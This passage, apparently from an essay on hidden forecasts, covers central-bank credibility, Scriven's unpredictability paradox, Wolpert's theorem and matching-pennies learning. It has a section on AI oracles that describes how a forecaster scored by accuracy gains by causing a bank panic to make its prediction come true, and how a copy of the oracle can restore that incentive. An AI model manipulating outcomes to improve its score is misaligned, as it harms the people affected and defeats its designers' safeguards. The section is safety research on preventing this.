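The public's expectation is still right on average, since it is two points too low for one kind of bank and two points too high for the other. The uncommitted bank gains only because committed banks exist, or because the public thinks they might. If the public knew that no bank could bind itself, it would expect 4 percent again.

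Over several years, an uncommitted bank has a reason to imitate a committed one. Suppose people start out thinking the bank is equally likely to be committed or uncommitted, and that an uncommitted bank would imitate half the time. After one year of zero inflation, they think the chance that the bank is committed is two in three, which makes a later surprise more valuable. In the last year of its term, an uncommitted bank no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so it is sure to choose 4 percent if it has not already done so.

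In Barro's model, an uncommitted bank keeps inflation at zero for a time and then lets it jump. The jump surprises people once, and from then on they expect high inflation. Before the jump, there is a period in which an uncommitted bank might let inflation rise at any time. With the numbers above and an interest rate of 5 percent, people expect inflation of about 1.9 percent throughout this period. Their trust in the bank grows each year, but so does the chance that an uncommitted bank will let inflation jump, and the two effects cancel out. People understand the whole strategy, but the bank can still surprise them because they don't know whether it is committed.

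### Hidden information and changing aims

A central bank may also hide what it knows about the economy. In *Monetary policy games and the role of private information*, Canzoneri (1985) analysed a central bank with a forecast of money demand that the public cannot check. When people want to hold more money, the bank can create more without causing inflation. A year of fast money growth could therefore be a sensible response to demand or an attempt to cause unexpected inflation.

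Oh and Garfinkel (1990), in *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information*, work through a close variant of his model. Suppose the bank wants people to expect its target of 2 percent inflation, and privately forecasts that demand for money will rise by 1 percent. An honest bank would let the money supply grow by 3 percent. Instead, it announces a forecast of 3 percent and lets the money supply grow by 5 percent, as its stated rule requires. Demand rises by 1 percent, inflation is 4 percent, and the bank blames a bad forecast.

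People can check that money grew as the rule required, and they eventually learn how much demand rose. But they can't tell a lie from an honest mistake unless the bank's forecasts are always perfect. They know the bank would gain by exaggerating, so they ignore its announcements and expect inflation above the target. The forecast stays private, and the bank can still use it to steady prices but not to surprise anyone. Oh and Garfinkel's bank would be better off if everyone could see its forecast, because people could then check whether it had kept to its rule.

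They also find that the bank may be able to say credibly whether its forecast lies in an upper or a lower range if it stops reacting to its forecasts and lets the money supply grow at a fixed rate. A false claim would move people's expectations so far that output would overshoot the bank's target. The bank therefore has no reason to lie about the range, though it would still lie about the exact figure.

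Cukierman and Meltzer (1986), in *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information*, study a central bank whose priorities shift over time between stimulating the economy and keeping inflation low. Only the bank knows its current priorities, and the public tries to infer them from past money growth. But the bank controls the money supply imprecisely, so a year of fast growth may reflect a change of priorities or an error, and people notice a change only gradually. Their expectations are rational and the surprises average zero, but the bank can still gain from the surprises.

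In a simplified version, the bank's aims change at random from year to year, although in Cukierman and Meltzer's model they persist. Suppose a point of surprise inflation is worth 3 to the bank in half of all years and 1 in the other half, so that it is worth 2 on average, as before. The bank chooses 6 percent inflation in the first kind of year and 2 percent in the second. The public knows the odds but not which kind of year it is, so it always expects 4 percent. Inflation is therefore two points above what the public expects when surprise is worth most to the bank, and two points below when surprise is worth least. The bank's loss is 3 in every year.

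If people could see which kind of year it was, they would expect 6 percent or 2 percent and the bank would never surprise them. Its loss would be 9 or 1, an average of 5. Hiding its current aim therefore lowers the bank's average loss by 2 a year, even though the public's forecasts are right on average. A binding rule of zero inflation would still be better for the bank in this case, but hiding its aim can be better than the rule if its aims vary enough.

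Cukierman and Meltzer find that, for the same reason, the bank may choose to control the money supply less precisely than it could. They suggest this explains the preference for ambiguity that an economist had recently documented at the US Federal Reserve.

*Augmented Information in a Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility and Inflation* (Balke and Haslag, 1988) extends the model so that the public can spend money to reduce the ambiguity about the bank's current aims, as financial firms do when they employ "Fed watchers". The better the public's estimate, the harder it is for the bank to surprise people, so the bank may want to make watching more expensive.

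Better watching also has the drawback of leading the bank to plan faster money growth. People who can estimate the bank's aims directly pay less attention to its past behaviour, so the bank gains less by restraining itself to keep their future expectations low. *What Kind of Transparency?*, a theoretical paper on central banks, finds that openness about how policy affects the economy is desirable but that openness about the bank's aims need not be.

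### How much people have to know

People can fully work out a hidden forecast this way only if they share the forecaster's theory and information and, if she is pursuing a goal, know what it is. Suppliers who don't know about the poor seed cannot reach 11, even with a perfect theory of the market. People who are unsure which of Barro's banks they face will guess that bank's inflation rate wrongly, even if they know everything else.

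A mistaken theory has the same effect. In many economic models before the 1970s, people form expectations mechanically from past prices. Suppose people expect last year's inflation to continue. After a year of zero inflation, the bank can choose 4 percent, surprise people by the full four points and reduce its loss to −4. The next year people expect 4 percent, and the bank would have to raise inflation to 8 percent to surprise them by as much again. Its loss would then be 8, compared with 4 if it stayed at 4 percent, so the bank benefits from such a surprise only once.

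Kydland and Prescott acknowledged that economists still debated whether people's forecasts are rational. They cited a test by Sargent that supported the idea and a 1969 study by Hirsch and Lovell that did not. The 1969 study found that forecast errors were systematically related to past sales, which a rational forecaster would have taken into account. Kydland and Prescott replied that the study may have measured expectations badly and that, even if it hadn't, people now knew about the error and should stop making it. The second reply is hard to accept because it could excuse almost any evidence against the hypothesis once it was published.

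Muth's argument is also strongest for large markets. The mistakes of thousands of firms largely cancel out unless most firms err in the same direction, and anyone who spots a common mistake can profit by correcting it. A single opponent, such as Moriarty, has no one else's errors to offset his own and nobody to sell him a better forecast.

He may also have no time to learn. Kydland and Prescott thought that people who do not understand the economy well would "grope" towards the right expectations as they saw the government repeatedly make similar decisions. A plan carried out only once gives people no chance to learn this way.

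## When an opponent can recompute the hidden forecast

An opponent who has a copy of the forecaster can give it the same facts, run it, and then do something other than what it predicts, all without understanding the theory behind it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that nobody can predict a person in this position, however much they know about him.

### Scriven's secret prediction

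Michael Scriven, a philosopher, started from self-defeating forecasts such as George Gallup's that Thomas Dewey would win the American presidency. He argued that these forecasts fail because someone who wants them to fail understands them, which can happen without publication. An insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record announces no forecast, but the driver can see what the agent expects and may take more care.

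Scriven then considered a case with no visible action either. Suppose a man only suspects that someone has made a prediction about him, and proving her wrong matters more to him than any difference between his options. He could choose at random, but if he knows what information she has, he can work out her prediction and avoid it. Compared with choosing at random, this raises his chance of proving her wrong from 50 percent to 100 percent when he has two options, but only from 90 percent to 100 percent when he has ten.

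Scriven assumes that the man wants to falsify any prediction about his choice, knows exactly what information the forecaster has, and can work out what it implies before he has to choose. If her information implied that he would go left, he would know this and go right, so it would have implied something false. Her information must therefore contain a mistake or imply nothing about which way he goes. A careful forecaster with true information can't reach a prediction at all. Scriven thought this was a more serious problem than having to keep a prediction secret, because a secret prediction is still a prediction.

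One objection is that if the psychologist really knew everything about the man, he would have to do what she predicted. Scriven answered with an experiment on himself. Someone predicts aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have said, so after ten rounds the chance that none matched is 1 in 1,024, and he has defied all ten. This shows fairly convincingly that a person can defy a prediction he has heard. Whether he can defy a hidden prediction still depends on whether he can work it out.

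Scriven listed ways in which the opponent might fail to recompute the forecast. The forecaster can be right if she has information he doesn't know about. Scriven advised her to save such information for when a great deal is at stake, since acting on it reveals it. She may also have a skill that nobody can explain, like an experienced doctor who can tell which patients will recover but can't say how she knows. Her success lasts only as long as the skill stays mysterious, because the opponent may find someone else whose judgements match hers. He can also go wrong by overrating her, as Holmes could by overrating Moriarty.

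An opponent with two options can't falsify two forecasters who predict different choices. In general, an opponent with n options can be sure of falsifying at most n − 1 forecasters.

Simon's theorem does not protect the forecaster from an opponent who can recompute the forecast. Scriven pointed out that a pollster who publishes a fixed point knows two things the voters don't: how they would have voted without the forecast and how they react to it. Someone rich enough to repeat the poll could learn both and then spoil the forecast. Scriven also applied the argument to God, who on this view can know what people will do only if he prevents them from knowing what he knows or takes away their ability to defy it.

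### Whether both sides can finish the calculation

Scriven's forecaster has to predict a man who is calculating what she will predict. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, noticed that the more he calculates, the more she has to calculate to predict him, which in turn increases the calculation he needs to reproduce hers.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each can finish only with at least an hour more than the other has. No pair of times meets both requirements. Lewis and Richardson compared the problem to an arms race, in which there may be no pair of arsenals that satisfies both countries.

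| Who finishes | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only the forecaster | She predicts correctly, and the opponent has no time to react |
| Only the opponent | She can only guess, and he can copy the guess and avoid it |
| Neither | One guess against another |
| Both | Her forecast is false |

Scriven's argument needs the last row, where both the forecaster and the opponent finish their calculations. If the forecaster doesn't finish, her failure shows only that she ran out of time, and if the opponent doesn't finish, we have no proof that she fails. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can finish the Compatibility Premise, and they see no reason to accept it. They suggest that an ambiguity hides it. For any given opponent, some forecaster could do enough calculation to predict him, and for any given forecaster, some opponent could do enough to avoid being predicted. It doesn't follow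 that any forecaster and opponent could both do enough calculation against each other.

The forecaster can't solve the problem by predicting the man's reaction and reversing her forecast, because he reproduces her final version however many times she reverses it. Scriven also can't simply assume that the man has unlimited time. The forecaster could then have unlimited time too, and neither would ever finish unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

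They say the premise should be rejected because it leads to Scriven's conclusion. That is not a proof, and it will not persuade anyone who finds the conclusion believable. More important for secrecy, they accept that for any forecaster there could be an opponent who makes prediction impossible for her. A forecaster who hides her forecast is therefore relying on having more computing power or more time than an opponent trying to recompute it.

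Philosophers later called the problem the paradox of predictability. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) argue that an observer outside a universe governed by strict laws could predict everything in it, but a forecaster inside it could not. In their version, the forecaster must predict which digit a machine will print by writing 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time. The machine then reads the slip and prints the other digit. If she writes 0 whenever she can't find a correct answer, everyone, including her, knows that the machine will print 1. If she wrote 1 instead, it would print 0. Her private forecast is therefore true but her written one is false, as with Palacio-Vera's forecaster, who announced seven eighths.

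Rummens and Cuypers reject the idea that speed explains the paradox, because a forecaster who could always wait until the last instant would hardly be predicting anything, and a fixed time for the forecast leaves the machine time to respond. This is a good answer when the machine sees the slip, since that takes no calculation. They regard the difference between seeing a prediction and duplicating it as not very significant in itself, but it matters for speed. An opponent who has to recompute a hidden forecast must finish his copy before he acts, so Lewis and Richardson's objection still applies to him.

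Much of the recent interest in the paradox concerns free will. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) rejects attempts to use the paradox to show that people can be free in a deterministic world, and argues that it has no bearing on whether such a world is predictable. Forecasters don't need to settle that dispute, because an opponent with a fast enough copy of their forecasting method beats them whichever side is right.

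### A copy of the computer inside the economy

The economists Roger Koppl and Barkley Rosser brought the problem back to forecasting in *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind* (2002), whose title is a line of Moriarty's. They adapted an argument by the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert. In their example, a computer forecasts the interest rate that a central bank will set, and the bank sets its rate to make the forecast false. The bank can do this even if the computer's owners don't publish the forecast, because the economy may contain an exact copy of the computer that produces the same forecast.

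The argument assumes that the copy has equal power, the same inputs and enough time. Suppose the forecaster's machine receives the data at nine, takes two hours and prints either 4 or 5 percent, and the bank meets at noon. A copy that starts at nine also finishes at eleven, and the bank has an hour to spare. The forecast is safe if any of the three assumptions fails:

- A machine half as fast would not finish until one o'clock, after the meeting.
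- A copy with last month's data might print 5 when the original prints 4. The bank would then set 4 percent and make the forecast come true by accident.
- If the data reach the bank at half past ten, its copy finishes at half past twelve, even if it is just as powerful and uses the same data.

The inputs include any random numbers the forecaster's machine uses. If the machine draws them from a source the bank can't reproduce, an otherwise perfect copy may produce a different forecast.

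Lewis and Richardson would object that this forecaster is not predicting as well as she could, because a good forecast of the bank has to allow for its copy. They would be right, but she would struggle to improve. To predict the copy's output, her machine would have to predict its own, and it can't do that by fully simulating itself within the same two hours. If it finishes by eleven, it has probably treated the bank as something simpler than a bank with a copy. A forecaster with a much larger machine would have done better, but that is little help to someone relying on secrecy.

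Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* proves that nobody can build a computer that is sure to predict every physical system outside itself before the events happen. The result holds even for infinitely fast computers, for worlds without chaos or quantum effects, and for a computer already given the right answer. It assumes only that the computer's power does not rule out an equally powerful computer elsewhere in the universe. Koppl and Rosser's copy corresponds to that second computer.

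Wolpert's most directly relevant result for opponents is that two distinguishable computers can't both be assured of predicting each other. Distinguishable means roughly that any input to one can occur alongside any input to the other. Suppose an operator asks machine A whether B will answer yes, and asks machine B whether A will answer no. If their answers match, only A is right, and if they differ, only B is right, so better programs can't make both right. The machines have to be distinguishable because otherwise it might be impossible to ask both questions at once.

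In the example, one machine is always right. The theorem likewise allows A to predict B reliably, as long as B can't do the same to A. It doesn't determine which of two rivals will have the advantage, or how often the other will be wrong. It rules out only a guarantee that covers all questions, so two machines could still predict each other correctly on nearly every question anyone cared to ask. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to think that any particular hidden forecast will fail, much weaker than the presence of an opponent who has a copy of the forecaster and wants to do the opposite of what it predicts.

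### No program always finds the best reply

Koppl and Rosser also returned to Holmes and Moriarty, and showed that no program can always compute a best reply in their game. A best reply is the choice that does best against what the other player will actually do, which for Holmes means getting off wherever Moriarty is not.

Such results are easiest to understand if both men let programs decide for them. Suppose Holmes had a program that could read the text of any program Moriarty might use and always name a station where Moriarty would not be. Moriarty gets a copy and writes his own program, which gives its own text to Holmes's program and sends Moriarty to whichever station that program names. (By a standard result in the theory of computation, a program can contain or reconstruct its own text.) Both men then go to the same station, so Holmes's program does not always find the best reply.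 It could avoid this mistake by never finishing, but then Moriarty's program would never finish either, and neither man would have a station to go to.

This argument shows that every program Holmes might use has some Moriarty who defeats it, but not that one Moriarty defeats every Holmes. If Moriarty's program has to decide within one minute and Holmes has slightly longer, Holmes can run that program on an equally fast machine, see which station it picks and choose the other. Moriarty can't do the same, because Holmes's program takes longer than a minute to run. As in Lewis and Richardson's table, the advantage goes to whoever can do more computation.

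### Death in Damascus

An opponent who believes that the forecaster is nearly always right can also learn a hidden forecast without a copy, a theory or any calculation. For example, in an old story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978, a man meets Death in the market at Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man rides a camel through the night to Aleppo, where Death is waiting. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because his appointment book had the meeting in Aleppo.

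Death never tells the man which city is in the appointment book, so the forecast is private. But the man knows that the book is reliable, so whichever city he chooses, his choice is strong evidence that the book names that city. If he decides on Aleppo, he would do better to stay in Damascus, and if he decides to stay, he would do better to leave. Neither choice is *ratifiable*, the decision theorists' term for a choice that still looks best to someone who has settled on it.

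This happens even if Death's forecasts are imperfect. Suppose the book is right 60 percent of the time, whichever city the man chooses. If he is 80 percent sure that he will go to Aleppo, he should put the chance that Death is there at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56 percent. Damascus then looks slightly safer, so he becomes less sure about Aleppo. If he comes to lean towards Damascus, the same calculation makes Aleppo look safer. His beliefs settle only when he thinks he is equally likely to go to either city. Tossing a coin then raises his chance of escape from 40 to 50 percent if Death can't foresee how it will land. If the book predicts coin tosses as accurately as his other choices, his chance stays at 40 percent.

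Death's forecast comes true even though the man anticipates it, because he learns it only through his own choice. When he changes his mind to escape the forecast, he also changes his evidence about what it was. Scriven's man can defeat the forecast about him because he knows it while he is still free to choose.

The two stories can't both be true of the same chase. If the man in Damascus had a working copy of the appointment book, he could look up the city and go to the other one, so Death would no longer be reliable. If Death is reliable, the man either has no such copy or can't read it in time. An opponent's faith in a forecaster's accuracy may therefore be a sign that he can't recompute her forecast in time to act on it, even though he can guess it at every moment of his deliberation.

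### An AI that scores better by changing the outcome

Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that only answer questions, which they call *oracles*. They hope an oracle would be safer than an AI that acts, but its answers can still change the world, so its designers have reason to want forecasts that nobody reacts to.

Designers could train an oracle with a *proper scoring rule*, an accuracy score that rewards honest forecasts as long as they can't affect the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated that assumption in a 1956 paper. Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues worked out how much goes wrong when it fails.

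In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. They chose a reaction function with three fixed points, so an honest forecaster could say 10, 60 or 90 percent and be correct once people had read the forecast. But an AI scored by squared error does better by announcing that a run is certain. By their formula, this makes the chance of a run 94.6 percent and the average squared error 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10 or 90 percent. The AI scores well when the outcome is nearly certain, and causing a panic is the easiest way to make it so, even though harming the bank is not its goal.

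They prove that every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which only the honest report gets the best expected score, has cases like this. If the reaction function is smooth and random in a fairly general sense, the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless that report lies at the edge of the range.

They also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reaction functions. The average gap between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10. For example, a report that put one outcome about 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low would have an error of that size. They call these toy cases, and a real oracle might have much less influence over most of the things it forecasts.

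Better scoring rules help to some extent. For a question with two possible answers and a known limit on how strongly people react, some rule makes the error arbitrarily small. But the rewards become very uneven, like paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule works, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier found that proper rules can reward manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts. In Chan's model, which allows for audits, a simple class of scoring rules removes that incentive for particular kinds of reaction.

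Another approach changes how the AI learns. Many learning methods adjust a forecast towards what happened without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed the outcome. An AI trained this way that starts by forecasting a 50 percent chance of a run ends at 10 percent, and one that starts at 70 percent ends at 90 percent. Both final forecasts are honest, and the AI did not choose between them. The bank's survival still depends on where the AI started, which is why *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* argues that the safest oracles would forecast only what they can't influence.

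### An oracle that answers as though nobody will read it

The *counterfactual oracle*, proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, is designed to answer questions about things it could influence while removing its incentive to influence them. Most of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with a score of zero as soon as it has answered, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process scores it for accuracy once the outcome is known. They call this an *erasure*.

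The oracle scores zero on any answer that people read, so its best policy is to assume its answer will be erased. Nobody reads an erased answer, so it can't affect the outcome and the reaction function is flat. The oracle then does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody hears from it. Even very rare erasures are enough in principle, because multiplying every score by the same small probability doesn't change which answer is best. But the oracle learns only from erasures, so it learns slowly when they are rare.

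Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast makes 70 percent of that, plus 60 percent of whatever figure people read. If people read a forecast of 6, its profit is 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8. The only forecast for this company that would come true after people read it is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its forecasts, but it stayed well above zero when people did, because every company then made 30 percent more than the network had forecast.

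The answers are thus forecasts of what would happen if nobody read them, which people then read. This is what someone asking for a warning wants. If the oracle predicts that a storm will flood a thousand homes, residents can put out sandbags, and the forecast has served its purpose if only two hundred flood. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about asking an oracle to identify future risks, where the best forecasts are those that lead people to prevent what was predicted.

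The design has drawbacks. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone has to give patients the treatment during an erasure, or there is no outcome to score. The automatic scoring must also be safe from manipulation. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the original design as a network of causes and effects. In that network, no path leads from the actual world to the oracle's score, so the oracle gains nothing by changing the actual world.

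### When another system can model the oracle

All of this depends on an unread answer having no effect, as the 1954 papers assumed of private forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe one way this assumption can fail. Suppose an erasure hides the first oracle's answer about a company's profit, and staff then ask a second oracle the same question. If the second oracle's answer is 6 and people read it, the profit is 7.8. A first oracle that predicts this will answer 7.8, so its answer no longer describes a world without forecasts. They therefore warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

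The same reasoning applies when outsiders can recompute the answer. Suppose investors have an exact copy of the oracle and its inputs, and react to the copy's answer as they would to a published forecast. Erasing the original answer then has no effect. The profit is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the oracle's answer whether or not anyone reads the original, so the only correct answer is 10.5. If the reaction is only a quarter as strong because few investors have a copy, the correct answer is about 6.5. An oracle trained on cases where its answer was erased would learn to give these figures, and its owners might still believe it was describing a world in which nobody had heard its forecast.

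The incentive to manipulate may also come back, depending on how the oracle reasons about its copy. Suppose an erasure hides the forecast made by the newspaper's AI, but depositors hold a copy of the AI. If the AI treats the copy's answer as fixed while it chooses its own, it does best by matching the chance of a run that the copy has already produced. Since the two answers are the same, it ends up at an honest forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent. If it instead reasons that the copy will say whatever it says, it does best by saying that a run is certain, even though it expects nobody to read its answer. Decision theorists disagree about which reasoning is right, for much the same reasons that they disagree about the man in Damascus. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* draws the corresponding distinction between an AI that reasons only from what its forecast causes and one that also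 counts what its forecast is evidence for.

To prevent unread answers from having any effect, a designer therefore has to keep the oracle's program and inputs secret as well as its answers. This is hard with an AI, because anyone who obtains the files can copy it exactly, and developers already run tests on copies of their own systems. Opponents may not need an exact copy, since a different system with similar training might answer a yes-or-no question the same way often enough to be useful.

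## Learning to predict an opponent from past behaviour

An opponent who has neither the forecaster's theory nor a copy of her may still have a record of what she has done. Moriarty might have notes on a hundred earlier chases. They would help him most if Holmes always followed the same rule, and much less if Holmes had also been taking notes on Moriarty and changing his behaviour as he learned.

### Estimating a rule that does not change

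A bank privately predicts whether each loan applicant will repay, and the applicant finds out only whether he was approved. Applicants who expect a refusal may try to look safer than they are, for example by holding several credit cards, which has nothing to do with whether they will repay. Computer scientists call the study of rules for this situation *strategic classification*. Their models usually assume that applicants know the rule, but many lenders keep theirs secret and applicants try to work it out. In Germany, one project collected data from volunteers to try to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit-scoring formula.

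*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that hides its lending rule from applicants, who estimate it from examples such as friends whose finances and loan decisions they know. The bank expects applicants to game its rule, but it sets the rule as though they all knew it exactly. The paper defines the *price of opacity* as the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. If the difference is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

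In one of their experiments, each applicant has a score drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and only those with scores of 0 or more deserve a loan. Raising a score by one point lowers an applicant's payoff by 1, and getting a loan raises it by 2, so nobody will raise a score by more than two points. The bank's best rule is therefore to lend to anyone who shows a score of at least 2. If the bank publishes this threshold, everyone who deserves a loan gets one, raising their score to 2 if necessary, and nobody else gains by doing the same.

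Suppose instead that the bank hides the bar and applicants get it slightly wrong.

| Where applicants think the bar is | Deserving applicants who miss out | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Everyone with a true score from 0 to 2 | 48% |
| 2 (correct) | Nobody | 0% |
| 2.1 | Those from 0 to 0.1, who think the bar is out of reach | 4% |

Applicants who guess slightly low waste their effort, because they raise their scores but stop just short. If guesses were as likely to be low as high, the price of opacity would stay near 24 percentage points however small the errors became. In the experiment, it was about 50 points when applicants had seen only a few examples. It levelled off near 30 points at about a hundred examples, although by then their estimates of the rule were almost perfect.

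Secrecy does not always hurt the bank. Its effect depends on the applicants whose result changes when they respond to their estimate of the rule instead of the true rule. Ghalme and colleagues prove that all of these applicants would get loans under a published rule but not under a hidden one. Hiding the rule therefore loses the bank the good customers in this group but protects it from the bad ones. Suppose the group makes up 10 percent of applicants, and the bank would make mistakes about 3 percent of applicants if it published its rule. Lending to a bad customer is a mistake, so at most 3 of the 10 can be bad customers and at least 7 must be good. Hiding the rule then raises the bank's error rate by at least 4 points, and this change in the error rate is the price of opacity. In general, the price must be positive if the group is more than twice as large as the bank's error rate under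 a published rule. It can be negative if most of the group would have cheated their way in.

They also used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, and simulated applicants who altered six details such as their available credit. Hiding the lending rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points when each had 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the deserving applicants who would have passed under a published rule failed under the hidden one. One simulated applicant would have got a loan on her true figures, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her figures and was refused too. The size of the effect among actual borrowers is uncertain, because the applicants' changes were simulated and the site's own risk scores stood in for whether someone deserved a loan.

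Hiding the rule makes the bank less accurate because the bank then doesn't know what applicants think the rule is. Ghalme and colleagues show that if the bank knew how applicants would misread its rule, it could correct for this and still learn a good rule. The crop economist had the same problem when she needed to know how much of her forecast suppliers had guessed.

Later work studies changing rules and partial secrecy. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Hiding the current rule can then multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly old rules lose their influence, so a γ of 0.9 gives a factor of 10. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, find that full disclosure is not always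 best either, and let the rule's owner choose the rule and how much to reveal about it. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a scheme that releases information gradually, so that qualified people learn enough to pass without unqualified people learning enough to cheat.

### Matching pennies

Holmes and Moriarty each study the other, whereas the bank in these models doesn't study any particular applicant. Each man's record of the other therefore partly reflects how the other responded to him.

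The simplest game of this kind is *matching pennies*. Two players, A and B, each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. A wins a dollar from B if the pennies match, and B wins a dollar from A if they differ. A is in Moriarty's position and B is in Holmes's.

In matching pennies, a player who tosses the penny wins half the time whatever the other does. If both toss, neither can do better by changing strategy, which makes this pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*, the only one in the game. Each player can then predict the other's odds exactly, but not which face will come up. B's private forecast that A is equally likely to show heads or tails stays true even if A works it out, but it doesn't help B win.

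### Prizes of unknown value

The coin-tossing solution depends on both players knowing what the game is worth to each of them. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* replaces the dollar with four different treats. The players meet once a day, and each knows how much he or she likes the treats and minds paying for them, but doesn't know the other's preferences.

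| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | B buys A an ice cream | A buys B a cola |
| **A shows tails** | A buys B some crisps | B buys A a milkshake |

Suppose B values the cola at $1.30 and the crisps at $1.10, and minds buying the ice cream as much as losing $2 and the milkshake as much as losing $3. If she thinks there is a 55 percent chance that A will show heads, she expects to lose 60.5 cents by showing heads and 63.5 cents by showing tails, so she will show heads for certain. If she thinks the chance is 56 percent, tails is better by about 4 cents, so she will show tails for certain. She is willing to toss her penny only if she thinks the chance is exactly 41 in 74, or about 55.4 percent.

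Foster and Young argue that this will never happen. B's forecast can depend only on her initial beliefs and on what both players have done so far. After ten days there are 1,048,576 possible records of play, so her forecast must be one of at most that many. The one forecast that would leave her indifferent depends on her tastes, which could have fallen anywhere in a continuous range. The probability that it matches one of the forecasts she could be making is zero, just as a dart thrown at a line has no chance of hitting one of a million points marked beforehand. The same is true on every later day, and for A as well as B.

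Both players therefore choose a definite face every day. Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and A expects tails next. He shows tails to match it. But if B predicts this, she shows heads and his forecast is wrong. As in the railway chase, no pair of choices suits both players, so at least one of them predicts badly every day.

The economist James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 to show that players who care only about their current payoff can't learn to play an equilibrium that requires them to choose at random. Players who also care about future payoffs are harder to analyse, because they might give up a payoff now to influence the other player later, and their play might sometimes be predictable, with no randomness at all.

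Foster and Young's proof for such players starts by supposing that both learn to predict. Since one player's gain is roughly the other's loss, they can't both correctly expect to come out ahead. Neither expects to do much worse than break even, because each could always toss a coin. So both expect to roughly break even. If A were almost certain to show heads tomorrow, B would foresee it, win tomorrow's prize and then toss coins, so she would expect to do clearly better than break even. Neither player can be that predictable, so both must be randomising for many days in a row. But a player will do this only if, for example, showing heads throughout those days is worth exactly as much to them as showing tails throughout. Foster and Young prove that the probability of a player having tastes that make the two exactly equal is zero.

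### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to two-player games that meet these conditions:

- One player's gain is the other's loss, apart from small private differences in taste, and in any equilibrium both players must sometimes use each of their options.
- Chance fixes each player's tastes once, before play begins, from a continuous range. Both players know the range and the odds, but each sees only his or her own tastes.
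- Both players always choose the best option given their forecasts, however small its advantage. They can be patient or impatient, as long as they count the future for less than the present.
- They see all of each other's past moves and have no other source of information about each other.

If the differences in taste are small enough, then for almost all tastes it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared gap between the player's forecasts and the other's true odds never shrinks to zero. Play also fails to settle near an equilibrium. The result holds whatever the players believed at the start and however they learn. Foster and Young also show that in games of any kind where tastes vary more widely, there is some chance of the same failure.

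Foster and Young's theorem doesn't show how bad the forecasts are or which player makes the bad ones. In a draft of the paper, they wrote that someone mispredicts in almost every period. In the 2001 published version, they claim only that forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

Even the best possible beliefs don't let B accurately predict the particular A she is playing. Suppose she has worked out the correct odds for all the people A might be, given everything he has done. If 55 percent of those people would show heads, she puts the chance of heads at 55 percent. But the A she is playing is either certain to show heads or certain to show tails, so her forecast is far off for him. Barro's public was in a similar position, with expectations that were right on average but wrong about the particular bank it faced.

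Foster and Young give the example of players who each assume the other will show heads as often as in the past and choose accordingly. When they play matching pennies, the share of heads over many days approaches the equilibrium share. An outsider could predict that share well even while the players went on misjudging each other day after day.

The least realistic condition is that players must notice even the smallest advantage. In the example, B loses only 3 cents by showing tails when she thinks the chance of heads is 55 percent. If she doesn't care about 3 cents, she can toss her penny, and the argument that she never randomises no longer works. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players like this, who form hypotheses about each other, test them against recent moves and choose nearly optimal replies. The impossibility result is therefore less secure for people,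 and for machines that round their calculations, than for perfect reasoners.

### A grain of truth

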